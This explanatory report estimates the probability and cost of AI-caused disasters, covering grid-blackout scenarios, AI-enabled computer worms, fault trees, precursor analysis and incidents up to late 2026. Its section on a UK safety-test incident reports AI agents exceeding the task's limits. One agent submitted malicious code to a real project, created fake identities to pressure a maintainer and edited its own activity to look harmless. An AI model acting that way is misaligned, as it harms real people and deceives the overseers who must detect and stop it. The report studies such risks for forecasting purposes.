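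In a scenario from Lloyd's, a blackout across 15 states, in an area that includes New York City and Washington, DC, leaves 93 million people without power. In one version, half the power returns within three days, but some areas wait up to two weeks. Lloyd's estimates the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion, so most of the loss would be uninsured.

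At the highest estimate, the 2003 blackout cost the United States roughly $200 per person affected, compared with about $2,600 at the scenario's lower figure. Fewer than twice as many people lose power in the scenario, so most of the difference must come from the damaged generators and the longer outage. Most of the $243 billion therefore depends on an attacker being able to destroy 50 generators in quick succession.

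Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but places it within the 1-in-200-year benchmark that insurers must withstand. Taken literally, this means a chance of at least 0.5% a year, or about 2.5% over five years. Expert reviewers checked whether the attack's effects were plausible, not how often such an attack would happen. The report emphasizes that it is a stress test rather than a prediction.

Henderson and colleagues estimate that cyber catastrophes of all kinds cause one loss of $100 billion to $250 billion every 206 years. The Lloyd's 1-in-200 benchmark is close to that frequency, but it applies to one attack on one country's grid. If that attack alone had a yearly chance of 0.5%, cyber catastrophes of that size should happen more often than once in 206 years. At least one of the two figures is probably inaccurate, or the benchmark is too loose to use as a probability.

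Critics of such scenarios object mainly to the lack of a common method. Henderson and colleagues cite a review of extreme cyber scenarios, including attacks on energy infrastructure, whose estimated losses ranged from 0.2% to 2% of gross domestic product. The reviewers then ran six extreme scenarios through one economic model of how disruption spreads between industries, and estimated losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The highest estimate is about a seventh of the lower Lloyd's figure, though the scenarios may not be equally severe. A common method makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the scenarios are realistic.

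### Dark speculation

A single scenario also leaves out every other way a disaster could happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose an institution that would keep writing AI disaster scenarios and have insurance underwriters, who price risks, estimate the probability and cost of each.

They modelled their approach on an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In one round, the programme described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for property damage, lost business and injured workers.

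The main input is a written story with named actors, a sequence of events and enough detail to estimate the damage. It should include at least one decision that would have prevented the disaster if made differently. This suits a necessary-cause test, because a reader can check whether the decisive step depended on AI. In the paper's AI example, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The attack could have been prevented if the AI company had spotted the request and alerted the authorities.

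An agency writes a story about a hypothetical disaster and sends it to underwriters, who estimate the disaster's probability and the loss if it happens. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have occurred. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes the result with the story, and starts another story. Keeping the writers and underwriters separate lets the underwriters give a frightening story a very low probability.

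The mathematics treats society's position as a random process with jumps. Call it X. After t years,

X = αt + σw(t) − J

The first term is a steady trend and the second is ordinary random variation. J is the sum of sudden losses from catastrophes, and the exercise estimates only J. If catastrophes of one kind arrive λ times a year and cause an average loss of ξ, they add λξ to the expected yearly loss. The estimate is the sum of λξ over all the kinds of disaster that people have observed or imagined. Carpenter and colleagues call this the process-knowable risk estimate, because it leaves out anything nobody has thought of.

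Suppose that software outages costing $5 billion happen once every ten years, an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year. The underwriters also consider two imagined disasters: a grid attack with a 0.5% yearly chance and a loss of $243 billion, and a chemical release with a 1% yearly chance and a loss of $20 billion. Together these add $1.4 billion, for a total of $1.9 billion a year. An analyst who looked only at the record would report $0.5 billion. The paper proves that, in general, analysts who don't speculate underestimate the expected loss by whatever part of the imagined risk they miss.

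The proof assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Nobody can check this, because the imagined disasters haven't happened. Scenario writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past disasters, and underwriters could share the same blind spots. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, but they have not yet tried the procedure on AI, so there is no evidence of how large the errors would be.

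Adding up scenarios is also difficult. An attack on a particular station on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so each scenario has to represent a class of similar events. If two classes overlap, the sum counts the shared risk twice. The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues note that a newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in a row. Publishing the scenarios might also help attackers, or an AI system trying to avoid the dangers people were watching for.

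The model's most serious weakness is ξ, the average loss, which must be finite. The part that calculates the value of more precise estimates also needs a finite variance, which a power law has only when k is above 2. Every exponent given here for blackouts and cyber losses is lower than that, and many are below 1, which makes the average infinite too. A physical limit on losses would make both finite, but ξ may then depend mostly on where the underwriters place the limit. They could avoid this problem by estimating the chance that each scenario costs more than $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, which would give an exceedance curve instead of an average.

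## Estimating from causes: computer worms and attacks on the power grid

A forecaster can also start from the people who might cause a disaster. For a deliberate attack, this requires four numbers: how many actors there are, how likely each is to attack in a given year, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Multiplying the first three gives the expected number of successful attacks per year, and multiplying that by the damage gives the expected yearly loss. For example, if 1,000 criminal groups each had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year and each attack had a 2% chance of succeeding, there would be an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year. If each successful attack did $5 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year.

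This method accounts for AI through its effect on the chance that an attack succeeds. If AI raises that chance from 2% to 6%, the rate triples to 0.6 successful attacks a year, and two-thirds of those would have failed without AI. AI's share of successful attacks, which is hard to estimate from the record of past outages, can therefore be calculated from an estimate of how much AI adds to attackers' skill.

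Halstead and Righetti (2026) applied this method in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. The study covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, and counts only economic damage.

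### What two worms cost in 2017

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Two worms used them within about two months. North Korea released WannaCry, which encrypted files for ransom. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to companies in many other countries.

Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The NotPetya figure relies mainly on Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies to a $7.3 billion fall in revenue further down their supply chains. Their total leaves out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. On the other hand, rival firms probably picked up some of the lost sales, so the total may overstate the losses it covers. Scaling up a Ukrainian minister's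 estimate of his country's losses gives only $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti extrapolated from the costs to England's National Health Service, and they consider anything from $1 billion to $4 billion credible.

Both worms could have done far more harm. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher activated after seven hours. NotPetya's makers had tried to confine it to Ukraine. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw both worms exploited before either attack, so many computers were already safe.

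The study's worst-case estimates vary enormously by method. WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. If that had continued for two more hours, the damage would have been about $6 billion; if for 13, $3.9 trillion. The larger figure is not believable, because defenders would have disconnected their machines and the worm would have run out of new ones to infect. Applying Ukraine's claimed loss of 0.5% of its economy to the whole world gives $408 billion. Replacing 5% of the world's two billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion, although the study's table gives $25 billion. Lloyd's 2019 worm scenarios range from $85 billion to $193 billion.

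Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the worms would cause about $100 billion in damage, just reaching LEAP's threshold. The real worms roughly matched or exceeded Manifold's $1 billion threshold but fell far short of LEAP's. For a major worm released today, the study uses $150 billion as a rough upper bound, because better security has made such attacks harder.

### Who is willing, and who is able

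The study argues that the main obstacle for most attackers is getting what it calls an elite exploit, code that takes control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. Developing one probably costs $100,000 to $1 million, mostly for the time of very skilled people. Everything else in building a worm is much easier.

Past attacks suggest that many people would release a worm if they could. Of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, 13 happened before 2005, when security was weak, and individuals seem to have launched most of those. Larger organisations have more to lose from releasing one. WannaCry, attributed to North Korea, collected only about $250,000 in ransom, far less than the country has earned from targeted thefts. NotPetya, attributed to Russia, also damaged Russian companies.

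Halstead and Righetti estimated the capability and willingness of five classes of attacker, and asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to do the same. Each cell of the table gives the median estimates from Halstead and Righetti, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

| Class of attacker | Can develop an elite exploit within a year | At least one is willing to attack in a year |
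|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0%, 0%, 0% | 99%, 90%, 99% |
| Individual professional | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 85%, 85%, 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6%, 1%, 25% | 4%, 60%, 90% |
| State team of 100 | 33%, 27%, 70% | 4%, 57%, 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95%, 94%, 95% | 3%, 35%, 5% |

Most people with the skill to build a destructive computer worm or attack the power grid lack a motive to do so. AI could matter a great deal here because it could give that skill to the many people who have the motive but can't currently act on it.

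To get a yearly probability, multiply capability by willingness for each class. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The capability term also has to include the rest of the work of building a worm, which the three groups estimated separately. Putting all the medians into the formula gives a rough yearly chance of 4% from the authors' figures, 26% from the superforecasters' and 38% from the experts'. The two such attacks between 2009 and 2025 imply a yearly chance of about 13%. Most of the gap between the authors and the experts comes from their disagreement about whether the most capable states would release a destructive worm.

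The formula has no separate term for the number of actors, which Halstead and Righetti say they might now prefer to include. Leaving it out can change the result a great deal. Suppose there are 50,000 individual professionals and one in 25,000 is willing to attack, so the chance that at least one is willing is 86%. If AI gives a random quarter of the professionals the necessary skill, the study's method multiplies 86% by a quarter to get 22%. But with two willing attackers on average, each with a one-in-four chance of being skilled, the chance that at least one is both willing and able is 39%. The study's method gives the lower answer because it assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable.

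### If AI supplied the missing skill

The survey asked respondents what would happen if AI removed the main obstacle. They were to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best AI models enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits after three months of full-time work. They were also to assume that the models had no safeguards and were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them.

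The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in two waves. The first, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents (13 superforecasters and eight experts). The second, around the turn of the year, had 17, including only four experts. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the evidence that left out the authors' estimates. The table shows the median answers from the first wave.

| Forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
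|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion, without further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion attack roughly triples in both groups. In the study's alternative calculation, which uses the capability and willingness estimates, AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. This figure covers only the first major attack, because that attack might inspire imitators or frighten companies into improving their security.

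The absolute estimates deserve less trust than the ratios between scenarios. Halstead and Righetti consider the $10 billion and $15 billion baselines implausible, because past worms imply expected losses of roughly $1 billion a year. The experts' baseline chance of a $10 billion attack is more than twice the superforecasters', yet the two groups nearly agree on how much AI would multiply it. A respondent who overestimates the risk from worms in general will probably do so in both scenarios, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio.

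The ratios also give an estimate of the AI share. Converting the superforecasters' chances to yearly rates gives 0.05 without the capability and 0.16 with it, so AI would be a necessary cause of about 68% of the attacks. The experts' answers imply 76%. Both shares are far above the 2% to 30% used earlier to illustrate accidental outages, but they apply only if the capability is freely available.

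If that world lasted for three years and the rates held steady, the chance of at least one $10 billion worm that would not have happened without AI would be 28% on the superforecasters' figures and 70% on the experts'. A forecaster who gave such a world a one-in-five chance, and ignored AI-caused worms in any other, would lower these to 6% and 14%. The rates may well change, since AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. According to the study, the danger will probably be greatest in the first weeks and months after a capable model appears, because AI can write a fix quickly but users still take time to install it.

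Restricting access should lower the risk. The median respondent in each group expected less danger from models that stayed on the developer's servers and refused to write exploits. Both also expected some benefit from giving selected defenders access four months before an open release, though several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

### Forecasts that soon looked conservative

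In the study's summary, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach the tested capability in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, but the body of the study gives 2030 and 2032. In April 2026, less than a year after the first wave, the AI company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. An earlier Anthropic model had produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

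Mythos did not clearly meet the survey's definition. None of its published exploits had every feature of an elite exploit, and the results came from expert teams with large computing budgets rather than moderately skilled hackers. Anthropic also at first limited access to about 150 organisations that defend software. Still, Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative and find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted model of this kind would meet the definition.

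Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. If Mythos was close to the tested capability, the forecasts were three to five years too late. An unexpected seven-month leap explains only part of that error, so the respondents must also have underestimated the trend itself.

The scenario also requires open weights, which adds a delay. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the most capable open-weight model it tested in 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though an unusually large jump may take them longer to match. The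 survey's dates are already out of date as a starting point for a forecast.

### How large would a grid attack have to be?

A worm can spread by itself once someone releases it, but attacking a power grid takes more sustained work. A second GovAI study, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, finds that AI would have more obstacles to remove for a grid attack. It estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. Such an attack would affect slightly more people than the Lloyd's blackout scenario and be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

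A rough calculation supports this. In December 2015, Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The insurer Allianz Commercial (2026) says the outage lasted six hours. That comes to about 50,000 person-days without power, against 700 million in the $100 billion attack, a ratio of 14,000. The ratio would be somewhat smaller with Allianz Commercial's count, which is hundreds of thousands of homes rather than people.

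The 2003 blackout lies between the two. If the 50 million people affected lost power for an average of one day, the total was 50 million person-days, a fourteenth of the total required for the $100 billion attack. The GovAI figures imply a cost of about $143 per person-day. At that rate, the 2003 blackout would have cost about $7 billion, which is within the $4 billion to $10 billion range of estimates of its actual cost, although those estimates are in 2003 dollars and cover only the United States.

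GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier. At the same cost per person-day, it would require about 70 million person-days of disruption. That is not much more than the 2003 blackout caused, so an attacker would have to reproduce something that has already happened by accident. This would still be difficult, because it is 1,400 times the disruption caused by the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

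Causing $100 billion in damage is harder than causing $10 billion because the power has to stay off. In the 2003 blackout, most of the equipment survived, so engineers could restart it. GovAI examined two ways an attacker could keep the power off, which were physically damaging critical equipment and triggering a cascade and then preventing recovery. In both cases, it found that the limiting factor was the ability to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than any single narrow technical obstacle that AI could remove.

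To carry out such an attack, lone hackers would need AI that could replace a large organisation, and GovAI argues that such a system would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already have what they need, so AI would add less to their abilities. Outside a war, fear of retaliation seems to hold them back. GovAI therefore concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly precautions against that scenario, and that $10 billion attacks may be a more useful warning level.

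By the earlier estimate, a day-long blackout the size of the one in 2003 could kill a few hundred people. A $10 billion attack on the grid could therefore pass LEAP's threshold for deaths while reaching only a tenth of its threshold for damage.

### Why most cyberattacks have done little lasting damage

Past attacks give some reason to doubt even the smaller scenario. The effects of cyber operations have mostly been temporary and reversible. The outage in Ukraine lasted hours. Since the full-scale invasion in 2022, Russian cyberattacks have caused some short interruptions there, while physical attacks on power stations and substations brought the grid close to collapse. Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used to wreck Iranian nuclear centrifuges, may have delayed Iran's programme by several months. The whole operation reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

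*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) acknowledges that cyberattacks have a reputation for small, temporary effects but argues that larger ones remain possible. More attacks would mean more chances for one to cause a catastrophe by accident. Human equipment operators are also a barrier that an attacker can't cross with code, and they help restore service afterwards. Replacing them with AI could weaken both protections.

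The historical record also depends on both what attackers wanted and what they could do. A state that deliberately keeps an attack small leaves the same evidence as one that tried for more and failed. Small past effects are therefore good evidence against frequent large attacks in peacetime, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a war or if a terrorist group gained new abilities. NotPetya is the clearest exception to the pattern, because its victims could not recover many of the machines it wiped.

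### Fault trees and expert judgment

Multiplying four numbers hides most of the steps between a decision to attack and a disaster. Engineers use fault trees to set out those steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use both on a large scale, to estimate the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident.

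Here is a small fault tree for a week-long blackout, with invented numbers. The attackers must gain access to enough sites (10%), trigger a large outage (30%) and keep the power off, either by destroying equipment (10%) or by disrupting the repairs (10%). The chance that at least one of those two methods works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. All three steps have to happen, so multiplying their probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.6%. Stockpiling spare transformers might stop attackers from keeping the power off by destroying equipment, which would lower the total to 0.3%. A single overall guess couldn't show how much that precaution would reduce the risk.

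When there are no failure records, the numbers in the tree have to come from experts. Structured elicitation means asking each expert precise questions separately, collecting their reasons and combining the answers by a fixed rule. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the experts' calibration as part of the process and warns against treating an AI model's test scores as a measure of risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model and what they attack.

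Even careful elicitation has limits. In the worm survey, estimates of willingness ranged from close to 0% to more than 60% for every class of attacker. The respondents couldn't discuss their differences, and most questions were about a hypothetical world, so nobody can ever score those answers.

### Where causal models go wrong

The steps of an attack can share a cause, as FirstEnergy's two servers shared a faulty program, and multiplying their probabilities then gives too low a figure. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. But suppose the attacker's AI is equally likely to be very good, with a 90% chance of success at every step, or poor, with a 10% chance. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time. AI makes this problem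 worse than it is for ordinary machinery, because one improved model can help with every step.

Willingness and damage can also depend on each other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a state that wants to be able to cause billions of dollars in losses on the US grid without making retaliation certain. Its attack would cut off about one million customers and 3 to 5 gigawatts of demand, at most 8% of the demand cut off in the 2003 blackout. A forecaster who multiplied the state's willingness to launch this attack by the damage from a national blackout would be combining figures for two different attacks.

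Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such links. Bayesian networks can represent them in a diagram where the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. However, each link adds more probabilities for experts to supply, and Jackson and colleagues point out that well-calibrated probabilities are hard to get.

A model's estimate also misses any risk its makers left out. Fault trees work well for a reactor because engineers can list most of the ways it can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that the assumption that most failures can be listed fits AI poorly, since AI systems work in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to notice. The worm study deliberately excluded worms that adapt after release and worms that combine many weaker exploits. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard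 and colleagues, 2026) presented a worm that adapts after release, built in what Scientific American describes as an isolated virtual environment. The worm study's estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year therefore covers only part of the danger from worms, though the existence of one adaptive worm doesn't show that such worms would be common or very damaging. But the estimate also assumes that AI brings no benefit to defenders, which makes the figure too high.

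Long chains of estimates can also look more precise than they are, because each added step makes the model look more thorough while adding another source of error. If a forecaster multiplies four estimates, each known only to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction. If all four errors point the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 81.

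Halstead and Righetti report 90% confidence intervals that span one to two orders of magnitude and ask readers to treat their results as rough guides to scale, which is about as much as the evidence supports. The 41% chance of a $10 billion worm is the median answer of at most eight experts, recruited because they were easy to reach, so one or two different recruits could have changed it considerably.

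## What AI incidents up to late 2026 show

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented event clearly qualifies as an AI disaster, even at the lowest thresholds in use (50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). A few come close, depending on how harm is attributed and what counts as AI.

### Has one already happened?

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed enough people to count as major disasters. Lion Air Flight 610 killed 189 people in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 killed 157 in March 2019. In both cases, a program called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The planes would almost certainly not have crashed without MCAS, so it passes a necessary-cause test, and the AI Incident Database lists the crashes. But MCAS followed fixed rules and had learned nothing from data. If MCAS counts as AI, so do the relays that spread the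 2003 blackout, and a base rate using that definition would be of little use for estimating the risk from today's AI.

Driver-assistance systems use machine learning. In 2024 the US road safety regulator identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot appeared to play a role. These were separate crashes, so they could qualify as a major disaster only under a rule that adds up deaths across crashes, and the total would still be well short of 50 deaths.

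AI-assisted military targeting is harder to rule out. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. These deaths could count under a test that includes deliberate use and adds up deaths across strikes, but not under one limited to malfunctions, because commanders intended the strikes. Under a test that requires AI to be a necessary cause of a single event, one strike would have to kill more than 50 people, and an investigator would have to show that the military would not have chosen that target without AI. Armed forces rarely publish the records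 needed to show this, so a qualifying event could already have happened without anyone being able to prove it.

AI-assisted fraud comes close to the financial threshold only when all the losses are added together. Rankiteo's *FBI Flags Cybercrime Losses Hit $20.87 Billion As AI Fuels Online Fraud* gives $893 million in reported losses for 2025, spread over 22,364 complaints to the FBI. At that pace, the total would pass $1 billion in less than 14 months. The true total may already be above $1 billion, because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI could confirm AI's role in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. The average AI-related complaint was for about $40,000, however, and criminals could have run many of these scams without AI.

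Figures from financial markets are larger but easier to dismiss. After hackers obtained customer data from South Korean banks in autumn 2026, demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by 20 trillion won ($15 billion) in 11 days, as Park reported in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). The drop was 15 times Manifold's threshold, but customers had moved the money rather than lost it.

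Large outages may become the hardest cases to classify. In November 2026, technology failures disrupted Microsoft platforms and several US federal agencies. Officials attributed most of these failures to technical faults rather than attacks (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). AI could still have been a cause, since a technical fault can come from code that an AI wrote. As AI writes more software, investigators will have to check for this after every major outage.

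### Why incident counts mislead

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents from 2024 in the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause, kind of harm and severity. Because the tracker takes its cases from the database, a rise in one does not independently confirm a rise in the other.

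A statistical model fitted to the database projects that the yearly count could be 6 to 11 times as high by 2030, or growth of 43% to 62% a year for five years. The model multiplies the expected count by a constant factor each year, but lets that factor change around 2021 and gives recent years extra weight. In tests that predicted the counts for 2022 to 2024 from earlier data, it was much more accurate than a simple average of recent years for 2024, when incidents surged, but it was not more accurate every year. The model also sets no upper limit on incidents, although growth should slow once most people and companies use AI.

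Even a correct forecast of the number of reported incidents would not be a forecast of harm. People submit reports voluntarily, so the count rises when journalists take more interest in AI or volunteers have more time. One person compiled about half of the reports in the database. Growing use can also raise the count even if AI becomes safer. For example, if use doubled every year for five years, it would reach 32 times its starting level. If incidents grew 6- to 11-fold over the same period, incidents per use would fall by 66% to 81%.

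The count also gives every incident the same weight. A sixfold rise in the count would mean a sixfold rise in the rate of disasters if small and large incidents increased in number at the same pace, but no rise if the whole increase came from small frauds and offensive chatbot replies.

Severity ratings could show which is happening, but they are not yet reliable enough. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated 10 incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several AI models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, which is a low standard. Incomplete reports were part of the problem, and better models can't supply the missing facts.

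### How precursor analysis works

A precursor is an incident that did little harm but could have become a disaster if something else had gone wrong. Nuclear regulators study precursors because reactor meltdowns are too rare for their risk to be estimated well by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began studying precursors systematically in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

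NRC staff start from reports that plant operators and inspectors file. They discard the trivial ones, take the failures that occurred as given, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, severely damaging the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 reports from 2024. Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors.

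To turn precursors into a yearly rate, add up their chances of having become a disaster and divide by the number of years observed. If n precursors in T years had chances p₁ to pₙ, the rate is

r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/T

Suppose there were 20 near misses in two years and each had a 1% chance of becoming a disaster. That gives 0.2 expected disasters in two years, or 0.1 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in three years is 26%. The table varies the 1% and keeps the number of near misses at 20.

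| Chance that each near miss would become a disaster | Disasters per year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 26% |
| 10% | 1 | 95% |

A 1% chance per near miss would be unusually high in the nuclear record. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a core accident, and only five of those had more than a 1% chance. The typical precursor had a chance between 0.01% and 0.1%. If AI near misses were like that, the answer in the example would be between 0.3% and 3%. AI near misses may well be more dangerous, since reactors have several independent layers of protection and much of the software that AI agents can reach has few.

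Assigning every near miss the same chance of becoming an accident also hides how much of the risk comes from a few events. Three of the 262 nuclear precursors each had more than a 10% chance of leading to an accident, so together they contribute at least 0.3 expected accidents. The 236 mildest contribute at most 0.15 in total. A regulator who recorded every event except the three worst would greatly underestimate the risk.

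Adding up all 262 gives between 0.36 and 3.6 expected core accidents over the 37 years. One happened, at Three Mile Island. That is consistent with the method, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak evidence for it. An early NRC report, on events in 1980 and 1981, listed reasons why such estimates could be too high and reasons why they could be too low.

The NRC has two advantages that anyone applying the method to AI lacks. The law requires plant operators to report certain failures, and engineers have detailed models of how a reactor's safeguards work together. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the NRC aims mainly to measure the risk from all US plants over a period. The NRC can therefore combine experience from many broadly similar machines. Someone forecasting an AI disaster has to combine incidents as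 different as a hacked bank, a misbehaving test agent and a faulty chatbot, and guess the chance that each would have led to a disaster.

### The UK test incident

The best-documented AI precursor of 2026 happened during a safety test. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

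In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because an agent had used the anonymity network Tor. They stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident.

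The incident would have become a disaster only if the maintainer had accepted the code, many important organisations had installed it before anyone spotted it, and it had caused serious damage. The last step seems the least likely, because the agent was trying to complete its exercise, which did not require causing damage. But NotPetya spread far beyond the country its makers were targeting, so the agent's code could still have caused unintended damage.

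AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases because human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented a worse outcome. The conditions were also unusual, since ordinary users don't get Mythos 5 with those filters removed, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes broke out of the task's limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

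In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies gave similar results. The same failure could therefore recur wherever people let such agents work unsupervised, which makes the July incident more worrying for a forecaster than a one-off mistake. Agents went out of bounds in 8% of AISI's runs, but that doesn't show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use, where the tasks, filters and monitoring are different.

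### Attacks on banks and companies

In other 2026 incidents, people used AI to break into computer systems. In October, South Korean regulators counted 16 financial firms, including four banks, hit by suspected AI-driven attacks. The attacks exposed about 100,000 personal records, including names, contact details and resident registration numbers, but regulators found no sign that account or card numbers had leaked, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

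That is a serious loss of privacy, but it falls far short of a $1 billion disaster. To cause that much damage directly, the attackers would have had to reach the systems that hold balances or make payments, alter or freeze them at several banks at once, and damage the backups. A run on the banks could also have caused it. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by 3%, and a much larger withdrawal could have forced the central bank to step in. Weak security was common among financial firms. Regulators found deficiencies such as missing updates at 130 of the 555 they inspected.

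Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which caused some downtime and gave some intruders a foothold inside networks (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with ordinary tools, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). To cause a disaster, an intruder would have had to get from an office network into equipment that runs a grid or a hospital, and then keep it out of service. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years.

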